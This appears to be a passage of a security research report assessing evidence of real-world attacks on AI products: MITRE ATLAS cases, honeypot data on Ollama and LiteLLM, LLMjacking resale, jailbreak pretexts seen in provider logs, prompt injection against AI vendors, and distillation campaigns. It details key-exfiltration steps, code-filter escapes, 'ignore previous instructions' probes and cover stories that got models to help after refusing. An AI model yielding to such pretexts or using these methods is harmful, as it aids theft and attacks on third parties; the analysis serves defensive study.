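| A printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | No | 1, 2, 4 |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter by way of a copied model | Yes | 2, 6 |
| Face-recognition fraud against a Chinese tax office | Yes | 3 |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | No | None |
| Sound that fools a speaker-verification system | No | 2, 3, 4 |

The most common shortcoming, in four of the eight cases, is that the attack would not get a real attacker what they want. For example, the conspicuous sticker on the hat shows that the wearer is trying to hide their identity, so it may attract more attention than an ordinary face. In the spam filter case, Raff and colleagues argue that fooling one model would not have been enough because other parts of the product were still working.

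The only case with no shortcomings dates from 2011, when Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying Google's results by tracking what people searched for in their browsers. Microsoft denied copying them in that way. Raff and colleagues point out that neither the copying nor its detection required machine learning.

The six categories mix the question of whether an attack really happened with the question of whether a company needs a hardened model to stop it. The third category is only about the second question. Raff and colleagues fault the tax-office case because fingerprints or cryptographic keys would have been a better check than a face, but criminals still stole $77 million by defeating an AI product. The tax fraud therefore counts, like the Bing case, as an attack by a hostile party outside a test. That makes two such attacks among the eight cases,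 though the accused company disputes one of them.

Their filter also explains why they found no black-box poisoning, despite looking for it. They suggest that such attacks are too difficult, but their introduction describes how Twitter users poisoned Tay without inside knowledge of the model. The final list omits Tay because the attackers did the work by hand. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of automated attacks, but it means we can't conclude from the empty category that black-box poisoning doesn't happen.

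The review is useful for checking claims that attacks are "real-world". It shows that published examples of sophisticated attacks came mainly from researchers, and that criminals would have little reason to use several of them. It is less useful as a guide to current products because none of the eight cases involves a chatbot or an agent.

### Repositories of AI harm

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that draws on news coverage. Both have a much broader scope than ATLAS. They would include a self-driving car accident or a discriminatory hiring tool, even if nobody attacked either product.

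Their totals also include criminal use of AI. The entry on deepfake-assisted phishing in MITRE's file refers to ten incidents in the AI Incident Database and one in the OECD monitor. In all 11, criminals used faked voices, videos or identities to deceive people. These cases are misuse of AI rather than attacks on it, so using either repository's total as a count of attacks on AI products would greatly overstate the number.

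The titles of those ten incidents also show how uncertain the evidence can be. Five contain a word such as "alleged", "reported" or "purportedly", a sensible caution with press reports, since a victim may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Two of the ten describe AI phishing calls aimed at Gmail users and may well be about the same scam.

Combining the repositories would create more duplicates. Tay is both incident 6 in the AI Incident Database and a case study in ATLAS. A combined count requires matching events one by one, then checking whether the AI was the target or the tool in each.

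### What gets into a catalogue

For a criminal attack to appear in ATLAS, the victim or someone else must notice it, recognise that it involved an AI product, and make it public. Somebody then has to write it up, and MITRE has to accept it. As a rough formula:

recorded cases = attacks × P(noticed) × P(made public) × P(submitted and accepted)

Exercises avoid most of these losses because the researchers always know that the exercise took place and usually want to publish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks and researchers carry out 20 exercises. Victims notice a tenth of the attacks and disclose a tenth of those, while researchers publish every exercise. If half of the published cases enter the catalogue, it will contain 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 incidents and 20 × 0.5 = 10 exercises. Exercises would outnumber incidents two to one, as they do among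 ATLAS's 18 oldest cases, even though real attacks were 50 times as common.

The true numbers could be very different. The example shows only that a catalogue's ratio of incidents to exercises is compatible with almost any real-world ratio. Comparisons between techniques have the same problem. If victims notice or publicise one kind of attack more readily than another, the catalogue will make that kind look more common relative to the other than it is.

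Contributors' interests also shape what the catalogue covers. MITRE developed a set of agent techniques in autumn 2025 with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Fourteen entries in the July 2026 file date from 30 September 2025, including planting instructions in an agent's memory and collecting passwords from its configuration. Ten months later, 13 of them were still marked Demonstrated, and one, stealing data through an agent's tools, was marked Realized. The number of agent entries therefore mostly reflects how much effort people have put into describing attacks on agents. The techniques may well deserve attention anyway, since agents were new and a vendor that tests them will see problems early.

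MITRE sometimes responds very quickly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial online summary of the catalogue, dates MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw to 9 February 2026 and attributes seven new techniques to it, though the summary says some of its details about the catalogue come from a security vendor. The dates in MITRE's own file are consistent with rapid work, with six entries dated 30 January 2026, including escaping from an isolated environment to the host computer and using a victim's agent to relay an attacker's commands.

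For comparison, the man with the wigs made his false claims between October 2020 and December 2021. MITRE added the case in October 2023, five months after his sentencing, when a court had already established who did it and how much he took. A report published within days can warn people who are still exposed, but it can include only what researchers can show at the time. The OpenClaw case study in the unofficial summary is called "Exposed OpenClaw Control Interfaces", which describes an opening for attackers, not necessarily an attack. Five of the six entries from 30 January were still classed only as Demonstrated in July.

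Surveys could fill some of these gaps. Asking a sample of companies whether anyone has attacked their AI products can reach victims who would never submit a case to MITRE. It also provides a denominator, the number of companies asked, which no repository has. But companies can't report attacks they failed to notice, and those that report none may not have been checking. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust, and other research that found most practitioners completely unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning.

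## What honeypots record

Incident catalogues depend on victims noticing an attack and reporting it. Honeypots avoid this problem because a decoy has no real users and its operator can record everyone who connects. In 2026, the security companies GreyNoise, Pillar Security, Zenity and Wiz published results from decoys that imitated AI software. The decoys recorded a great many attempts to find models that anyone could use for free, a smaller number of serious attempts to break into the software around models, and almost nothing resembling adversarial machine learning.

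### How an AI honeypot works

Many of these decoys imitate Ollama, which runs models on the owner's machine, or LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers and holds their keys. Both programs listen on well-known ports, and owners often leave them open to the internet without a proper password. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a fleet of decoys in several clouds and regions. This spread helps researchers distinguish scans of the whole internet, which reach decoys everywhere, from attacks on a particular target.

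A low-interaction decoy sends back plausible answers but doesn't run anything the visitor submits, so it records only what the visitor tried. A high-interaction decoy is a working or nearly working installation, so the operator can watch what an intruder does after getting in. According to Zenity Labs, attackers can use a decoy that is too permissive to attack other people, but one that is too rigid looks fake, and the operator learns very little from it.

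Honeypots provide stronger evidence when they let attacks run. Zenity's decoys received code that seemed to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM, but its researchers had to replay the code on a vulnerable copy of the software in their laboratory to show that it worked. Wiz's decoys let intruders run commands and install cryptocurrency miners, so Wiz could report effects as well as attempts.

Most honeypot reports lead with a number of "sessions", but honeypots define the term differently. GreyNoise's *Project Swarm Glossary* defines a session as a single captured interaction between a remote computer and a decoy, and its *Get Sessions* describes sessions as individual network connections. A session can be short. The sample record in GreyNoise's *Sensor Activity Feed User Guide* lasted three seconds and contained seven packets of data. TANNER, an open-source web honeypot, groups one visitor's requests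 into a session that expires after 75 seconds by default, according to its *Sessions* documentation. If someone opened 100 connections within a minute, GreyNoise would count 100 sessions and TANNER would count one.

Session counts also depend on the number of decoys. A fleet of 100 identical decoys will record about 100 times as many sessions from an internet-wide scan as a single decoy. Totals from different companies are therefore not comparable, and a company's total can rise simply because it added decoys.

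### Looking for models that answer

GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 (about 88%) came from two addresses over eleven days from 28 December. The two addresses went through a list of more than 73 model endpoints covering every major developer, and sent short, harmless messages, such as a question about how many states the United States has. The replies would show which models were really there. GreyNoise believes the sender was looking for misconfigured gateways that give outsiders access to paid commercial models.

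The most common message was "hi", which GreyNoise counted 32,716 times. The five messages it lists appeared 88,570 times in total, about 8,000 more than the number of sessions in the burst. Some sessions may have contained several messages, or the list may include messages from other senders. Either way, in most of the 91,403 "attack sessions", somebody was checking whether a model would reply.

GreyNoise attributed the burst to a professional threat actor, because the two addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 known flaws in other software. The other campaign in its data used server-side request forgery, which makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choosing. That campaign came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same software fingerprint. The senders confirmed their successes through a callback service that security testers use.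 GreyNoise thought they were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, though the scale and a spike over Christmas suggested that they were pushing the limits of acceptable research.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports the same kind of probe in March and April 2026, in a few dozen requests from three IP addresses. In each request, the sender told Ollama to download a model from a web address they controlled. Zenity Labs leaned towards a malicious explanation because reputation services had flagged the IP addresses and one of them belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This evidence is weak because reputation services also flag researchers who scan the whole internet, and anyone can use Tor. The senders' intent is therefore best graded as "unknown".

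*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes Pillar Security's decoys, which imitated common mistakes in setting up AI servers. It reports 35,000 sessions "over 40 days" and an average of 972 a day. These figures are slightly inconsistent. The daily average rests on a period of 36 days, while 40 days would give an average of 875.

Only some of the 35,000 sessions belonged to Operation Bizarre Bazaar, Cohen and Fogel's name for a scheme for reselling access to models. A separate campaign targeted servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools such as databases and file systems. By late January, that campaign made up 60% of the traffic, and Cohen and Fogel had found no confirmed link between the two.

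One address behind GreyNoise's burst accounted for 30,514 sessions. Cohen and Fogel say the resellers used the same address to test servers they had found. The two companies' findings therefore support each other on what happened, but they partly describe the same operator, so counting them as two independent waves of attacks would count that operator twice.

Zenity Labs' decoys recorded similar behaviour between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Zenity counted about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was responding, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for the list of available models, from roughly 1,000 addresses. Only 446 requests asked a model to identify itself. Two automated sources sent a combined total of about 44,000 greetings. One greeted each of eight models exactly 2,619 times, and the other tried 31 models while cycling through 40 possible keys. If Zenity included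 these greetings in the 60,000 requests, the two sources sent nearly three quarters of them.

Zenity nevertheless reports a total of nearly 10,000 attack attempts, so it must have left out most of this reconnaissance. Without the eleven-day burst, GreyNoise's total would have been 10,934. The two companies' published totals differ by a factor of nine, and much of that gap arises because they differed on whether to count a greeting as an attack.

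### Breaking into gateways

A gateway is a better target than a single model because it holds so many keys. Wiz notes that one LiteLLM server can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini, along with permissions in the company's cloud and connections to internal tools. The attempts against LiteLLM are the most serious attacks in the honeypot reports. (They are separate from the malicious release of LiteLLM in March 2026, which reached users through the package itself.)

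Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* covers a flaw in a feature that lets LiteLLM administrators write small Python programs to check traffic, for instance to remove personal data, and test them before use. The test page was supposed to block dangerous code by searching it for forbidden words. Attackers assembled those words from fragments while the code was running, then used Python's internal objects to recover the functions that LiteLLM had removed. They also needed the gateway's master key, and their requests contained 47 different guesses, including the example key from LiteLLM's documentation, which some administrators never change.

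Zenity's summary says that attackers were exploiting this flaw within five days of its disclosure. The detailed record is less dramatic:

- 10 April 2026: the flaw became public.
- 15 April: LiteLLM released a fix, and the decoys received 520 identical requests. Each contained a harmless program that returned a fixed value, which would tell the sender whether the guessed key worked and whether the server ran submitted code.
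- May: code that tried to escape the restrictions arrived, from different addresses. Some of it tried to read the server's stored keys, and some tried to run system commands.

Of the 569 requests up to 24 May, at most 49 went beyond the harmless check. The five-day figure is correct for the first probes aimed at this flaw, but an administrator who installed the fix by the end of April would have done so before any real exploit reached these honeypots. Elsewhere, Zenity Labs write that attackers sometimes tried to exploit LiteLLM flaws within a day of publication. The two flaws they name are this one and one from 2024, so the one-day figure may count from a different event, such as the release of the fix.

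The older flaw shows more knowledge of the product. LiteLLM has a button that tests whether a model's settings work. The settings include the address of the model provider and a key, and the key can be a reference to a value stored on the server. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes how attackers used this:

1. The attacker asks the gateway to test a connection and gives the attacker's own server as the provider's address.
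2. In place of a key, the attacker enters a reference to the gateway's master key.
3. The gateway looks up the real key and sends it to the attacker's server as part of the test.

LiteLLM had fixed a simpler version in 2024, but the fix checked only the top level of a request and missed the same setting one level down. Zenity Labs recorded 2,721 requests from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. Nearly all used the test button, and each address was active on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests one automated tool. The requests also included labels showing which victim each stolen key came from. A researcher checking for the flaw would have little reason to collect the keys on a private server and label them by victim, so these details are much better evidence of an adversary than a callback or a greeting.

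Wiz watched decoys of LiteLLM and several other AI programs for 90 days and published the results in August 2026. The report gives no session counts, but its account of what intruders did after getting in is the most detailed of the four. Wiz recorded attacks on two flaws in the part of LiteLLM that handles MCP. One, which Wiz had discovered, made any password work, even a single letter, because a failed login check returned a user with no restrictions. Attackers used this flaw to request the list of models.

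The other flaw gave attackers control of the machine. LiteLLM could test a new MCP tool server by running whatever start-up command the user entered. Attackers entered a command that downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, then replied as a real tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. The command then deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory. The attackers got results back by putting them in the description of a tool that didn't exist.

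This flaw also matters outside honeypots. The US agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with another so that the attacker doesn't need to log in.

The gateway's master key was not in any file on the disk, so some intruders ran a short Python program to read it from LiteLLM's memory. On another decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator would expect to see that folder on a machine with AI tools. Wiz also reports "blind prompt injection" but did not capture a prompt, so this report adds little to the evidence.

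### Attack agents on borrowed models

Some visitors wanted a model to power attacks on other people. Zenity Labs describes three such operators in the spring of 2026. They entered the decoy's address in an ordinary program as if it were their own model server, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

The operators' instructions were unusually easy to read because a model server of this kind keeps nothing between requests. The program must send the agent's full instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far with every request. One operator sent 140,000 characters of instructions for Strix, an agent that looks for security flaws, and pointed it at a French auction site. Repeated retry commands suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity's decoys blocked the attempt. A second operator sent the definitions of 150 hacking tools from a package called HexStrike AI, but named no target.

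The third used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but replaced its standard instructions with an invented job title, a claim of full legal authority and an order not to give warnings or refuse. This jailbreak attempt is the most direct attack on a model's behaviour in Zenity's published cases. The new instructions were written to make reverse-engineering work sound like routine auditing, but the user's messages were only test greetings. Zenity Labs captured only one version of the instructions, so the operator's method is unknown.

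Sysdig, another security company, reported a similar case in June 2026, in which an attacker used an open Ollama server as the reasoning engine of an automated attack tool. The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.29.26* (2026) adds that the researchers captured the tool while its author was still developing it. According to Sysdig, open servers appeal to attackers because such a tool makes hundreds of model calls per attack, and an open server neither limits usage nor charges the attacker for it.

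Other visitors to Zenity's decoys just wanted computing power. Zenity describes a group that was running a five-agent workflow and had used up its paid credits. The group's software listed the decoy as a backup model provider and switched to it automatically when other providers failed.

### LLMjacking as a business

The name for this kind of theft comes from Sysdig. In May 2024, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who had entered a system through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a common framework for building websites. They stole cloud credentials and used a script that could check keys for ten AI services. They tested keys without running a model by sending a request with an impossible length limit of −1. An error about the limit meant that the key worked, while an "access denied" error meant that it was useless. They also checked whether the victim was logging prompts.

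Brucato found traces of a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of many stolen accounts and lets customers use them without seeing the keys. He took this as a sign that the attackers planned to sell access. He also calculated how much a victim could lose. At the quota then in force, an account could process 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per minute in each of four regions, at an average of $0.016 per thousand:

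500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is the maximum possible loss, not an observed one. To reach it, an attacker would have to use the full quota in all four regions all day without anyone stopping them.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold increase in the model requests the company observed in July 2024. According to CyberInsider's summary of the same research, most of the prompts were for role-play, and many attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where large technology companies have restricted access to their models. These customers want to use a model for ordinary purposes but can't buy access or don't want to pay for it.

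Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* describes more than a dozen proxy servers that the resellers ran on stolen credentials. One added DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release in December 2024, and another held 55 DeepSeek keys. Sysdig also saw attackers move from using models already available in a victim's account to trying to enable new ones, much like the intruder in Google's September 2026 report.

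The best evidence of harm to real customers comes from a court case. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. Members collected publicly exposed customer credentials, used them to enter AI accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making banned content. The users often made sexual images of celebrities.

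Storm-2139 stole accounts and also attacked the product's protections, since the product would still have refused many of these requests from a stolen account. Microsoft kept the prompts out of its court filings, so outsiders can't tell how its safeguards failed. Microsoft's description of the case is also one side of a lawsuit, although a court did allow it to seize a website that the network depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors. An anonymous emailer told Microsoft that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspects that several of the people who emailed it about the case were members of the network trying to blame each other.

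By January 2026, resellers were advertising more openly. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel investigated advertised on Discord and Telegram, accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, and offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. They report that scanners find open AI servers, a second set of machines tests those servers two to eight hours later, and the marketplace then sells access.

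The evidence for the marketplace is stronger than the evidence for the whole chain. The marketplace's administration page displayed a greeting in the name of "Hecker", and it shared technical settings with another service that Cohen and Fogel connect to the same person. The address that tested the servers was in the same block of 256 addresses as the marketplace, at a hosting company that tolerates abuse, but such a company may rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated criminals. None of the evidence they list for the attribution shows that access taken from a decoy was later offered for sale. Their account fits GreyNoise's burst, in which the sender asked Ollama servers for commercial models that Ollama doesn't normally provide, because a reseller would want open gateways with paid keys behind them more than servers running free models.

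### What the attackers needed to know

The table places the main activities on the layers of an AI product from the start of this report.

| Activity | Main layer attacked | Knowledge of AI software needed |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting models and listing them | Serving software | Standard addresses and message formats |
| Making Ollama contact an outside server | Serving software | How Ollama downloads models |
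| Escaping LiteLLM's code restrictions | Serving software | Where LiteLLM runs submitted code; the escape itself is ordinary Python |
| Stealing keys through the connection test | Accounts and keys | How LiteLLM stores and looks up keys |
| Starting a miner through a fake tool server | Serving software | What reply an MCP tool server gives |
| Reading the master key from memory | Accounts and keys | The names of LiteLLM's internal variables |
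| Running an attack agent on a decoy | Serving software, left open | How to enter a server address in a program |
| Using stolen cloud credentials | Accounts and keys | How each cloud service reports errors and limits |

Several of these steps required knowledge of AI software, and a general-purpose tool for stealing passwords would have missed the master key. But as Wiz points out, that knowledge may belong to whoever wrote the tool rather than the person using it. A competent web developer who had read LiteLLM's code could have devised all of the steps without knowing how models learn or compute their outputs.

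Some traffic did target the model through its prompt. Cohen and Fogel list attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions and requests telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Zenity Labs saw similar messages, along with requests to list files on the server. These are direct prompt injections, but they are simple and part of a routine check of what an open server can do. Cohen and Fogel classify the "ignore previous instructions" requests under ATLAS's jailbreak technique, though a reader who saw only that label might imagine something far more elaborate.

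Of the four tests of resemblance to academic work, these attacks meet only the one for access. Anyone who finds an open model has black-box access, but so does every paying customer. The goals were free computing, keys, mining and attacks on other people. Thousands of identical greetings would not help anyone copy a model. Brucato mentioned extracting training data as another possible motive in the 2024 case, but offered no evidence for it.

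The attacks were automated but showed no sign of optimisation. The scanners worked through fixed lists of models, keys and questions, and none of the reports describes a tool using a model's answers to improve its next input. Attackers escaped LiteLLM's restrictions by rewriting forbidden code until a filter accepted it. This differed from evading a model, because the filter was a list of words. The constraints also differed, since an attacker had to guess a key or get past a time limit of about five seconds, but could otherwise write anything.

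### What decoys cannot see

Much of this pattern follows from where the decoys were. A honeypot on the public internet records people who scan the internet. An attacker trying to get into a particular company's employee-only assistant has no reason to contact an unknown server unconnected to that company, so the honeypot will not record them.

Decoys may not represent all open servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama servers exposed to the internet, found 32% of them at the largest cloud companies and another 32% on home and telecom networks. Zenity placed its decoys with cloud providers, so they cannot show whether attackers treat home connections differently, for example because they expect weaker hardware.

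These decoys would miss almost all attacks delivered through content. An attacker who hides instructions in an email or a web page waits for an agent to read them, while the decoys in these reports wait for an attacker to contact them. EchoLeak needed an employee with a mailbox, confidential documents and a question for Copilot, and an imitation of Ollama has none of these. Observing such attacks would require a decoy agent that reads email or web pages and has believable data to steal. The four deployments recorded no indirect prompt injection, but that is very weak evidence about how common it is.

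Other attacks only make sense against a valuable model. Nobody would pay to copy a model that is free to download, or send thousands of queries to learn how to evade a fraud detector that protects no money. Attackers also can't optimise against a decoy that returns prepared answers, because its replies don't change meaningfully with the input. Many would recognise the decoy by asking the same short questions that GreyNoise recorded, and leave.

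Putting a commercial model behind the decoy would help, but the operator would then be paying for criminals to use it and might help them attack someone else. The decoy would still attract people looking for that kind of model. The value of an insurer's claims model or a bank's identity check depends instead on real payments and accounts, so attackers could be testing such products every day without leaving any trace in these honeypots.

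## What model providers see in their own logs

Attackers have reason to copy a commercial model and to get past its refusals, but not to do either with the free model on a decoy. The companies that run commercial models can see both kinds of attempt in their logs, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published findings from theirs. State-linked and criminal users mostly got past refusals by inventing a role or rewording the request. Rival AI companies copied models by sending millions of requests through thousands of accounts, and one of these companies came close to running an automated search for prompts that work.

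### What a provider can observe

A provider normally has the text that goes into and out of the model, along with the time, network address, account and payment details. If the customer is running an agent, that text includes the results of the agent's tools. The provider can therefore notice some operations very early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that a social media company usually notices an influence campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see the operators planning it. Once the campaign goes live, Anthropic loses sight of it and has to rely on public sources and other companies. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to one campaign in Kenya.

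An account doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic banned one account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and anyone using a stolen key looks like the key's owner. Some services also promise not to retain customers' text, which leaves investigators with little to read afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation, so one company's logs may contain only part of it.

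Providers publish a selection of what they find. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample isn't random. The share of account holders they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

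About 84% of the account holders used Claude for "defense evasion", which in ATT&CK means hiding from a victim's security tools, not getting past Claude's refusals. Almost all of the activity was criminal use of AI against other targets. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Neither publication reports how often attempts to get past refusals succeed, which is what a tester would most like to know.

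Providers catch careless users more easily. Iranian operators hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in their conversations with Claude. Someone who keeps to a consistent cover story is much harder to find, because a good pretext and an honest request can look identical in a log.

### How users got past refusals

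The clearest published example is from Google. A user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition on practice systems, and Gemini helped. Google reports that the user kept using this pretext for several weeks while working on phishing, exploitation and web shells (scripts that let an intruder send commands to a hacked web server). iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes the user as China-linked and adds that an Iranian group posed as university students.

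According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT31, a Chinese state-linked group, similarly posed as a security researcher. It claimed to be trying out the HexStrike hacking tools, which also turned up on Zenity's decoys, and had Gemini plan tests against particular US targets. Such roles are useful cover because real students, competitors and researchers ask the same technical questions.

Anthropic's September report describes several other approaches:

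| Approach | What the user did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | A Russian operator scored radio staff on political loyalty, then relabelled the criterion after Claude flagged it | The scoring continued |
| Softer wording | The builder of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder language after refusals | Work towards the same capability continued |
| Asking again | A user linked to Chinese security services repeated a refused request for a report on suppressing dissent | Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens |
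| Asking for software | Iranian surveillance units requested tools as well as profiles of people | Claude refused explicit profiling but not many of the software requests |
| Changing models | A platform for life scientists redirected requests that Claude would refuse | A competitor's more permissive model received them |

The life-science platform's developer wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the system's code because the developer presented the job as fixing excessive refusals. In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so a researcher spent weeks working with two of its weakest models instead. Both people responded to refusals by using different models rather than giving up.

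Evidence that people deliberately split tasks to hide their purpose is weaker. A Russian buyer used Claude for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and each request looked mundane although the overall aim was to evade trade controls. The operators of a fraudulent dating service gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic does not say that the buyer or the operators divided their work to avoid refusals, and ordinary business tasks come in small pieces anyway.

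Criminals can also buy a finished jailbreak without needing to know how it works. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Xanthorox, an underground service that was advertised as having its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

A person could have done all of this by typing, and none of these cases involved a program that searched for better wording. The same September report shows that attackers can automate this kind of search, because a Russian espionage group had AI agents rewrite its malware repeatedly until security products no longer detected it. Attackers may not have bothered to automate ways around refusals because a cover story was enough.

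Alternatively, some attackers may optimise their prompts on a downloaded model and send only the best result to Claude or Gemini. The provider's logs would then contain one strange or unusually effective prompt and no record of how it was developed. The published cases are therefore better evidence that simple pretexts work than that nobody uses anything more complicated.

### Prompt injection against AI companies

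A provider may also see an attack on another company's AI product if the attacker uses the provider's model to carry it out. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. The group injected malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and obtained the system's credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several model providers. It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to access an unreleased Claude model, but it never did.

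The evidence of harm is good, because the group switched to using the vendor's stolen keys for its own work, and Anthropic can see how people use keys to Claude. The evidence about the method is harder to assess from outside, because Anthropic doesn't publish the injected instructions or explain how they reached a model. If they arrived in material that a model was evaluating, this was a real incident of indirect prompt injection, a technique that MITRE still labelled "Demonstrated" in its July 2026 file. Anthropic also reports that several attackers used prompt injection to take keys from services built on LiteLLM, but it doesn't publish the text of those injections either.

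### How distillation works

Developers call the original model the teacher and the imitation the student. Distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer collects questions that cover the skills it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It removes bad answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when it receives the same questions.

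A language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. That token adds about 2.3 to the loss if p is 10%, and about 0.1 if p is 90%. The calculation uses the student's weights and the teacher's text, so the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

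The teacher can also score several of the student's answers against a list of criteria, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude for this kind of scoring.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning is more useful to a copier than the final answer because a student model can learn from each step. Providers therefore summarise or hide it, and copiers put a lot of effort into recovering it. In one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, attackers tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning by giving it a rule about which language to think in. Google Threat Intelligence Group took the breadth of questions as a sign that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it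 recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, got past Anthropic's defences and recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's interface returned a coded reference to that reasoning so that a conversation could continue. The companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning.

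One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Of all the cases in these reports, this is the closest to automatically optimised prompting. But selecting the techniques that work is only part of optimisation, and Anthropic doesn't say how the lab produced them or whether it went on to improve the successful ones.

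### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic made its first allegations on 23 February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. In September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the figures it published for both rounds.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
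|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agents, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Reasoning, agents, software engineering |
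| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, grading |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |

The totals cover periods too different in length to be used as a ranking. DeepSeek's second total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot if its figure covers all of May, June and July. The increase since February may also be partly due to Anthropic getting better at detecting and attributing this traffic.

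An exchange isn't necessarily a stolen training example, either. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share.

This relaying also exposed data from customers who weren't involved in the dispute. The forwarded requests included a Chinese company's internal plans and working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers had sent this data to a Chinese provider, but it ended up in the logs of an American company, whose analysts then read it.

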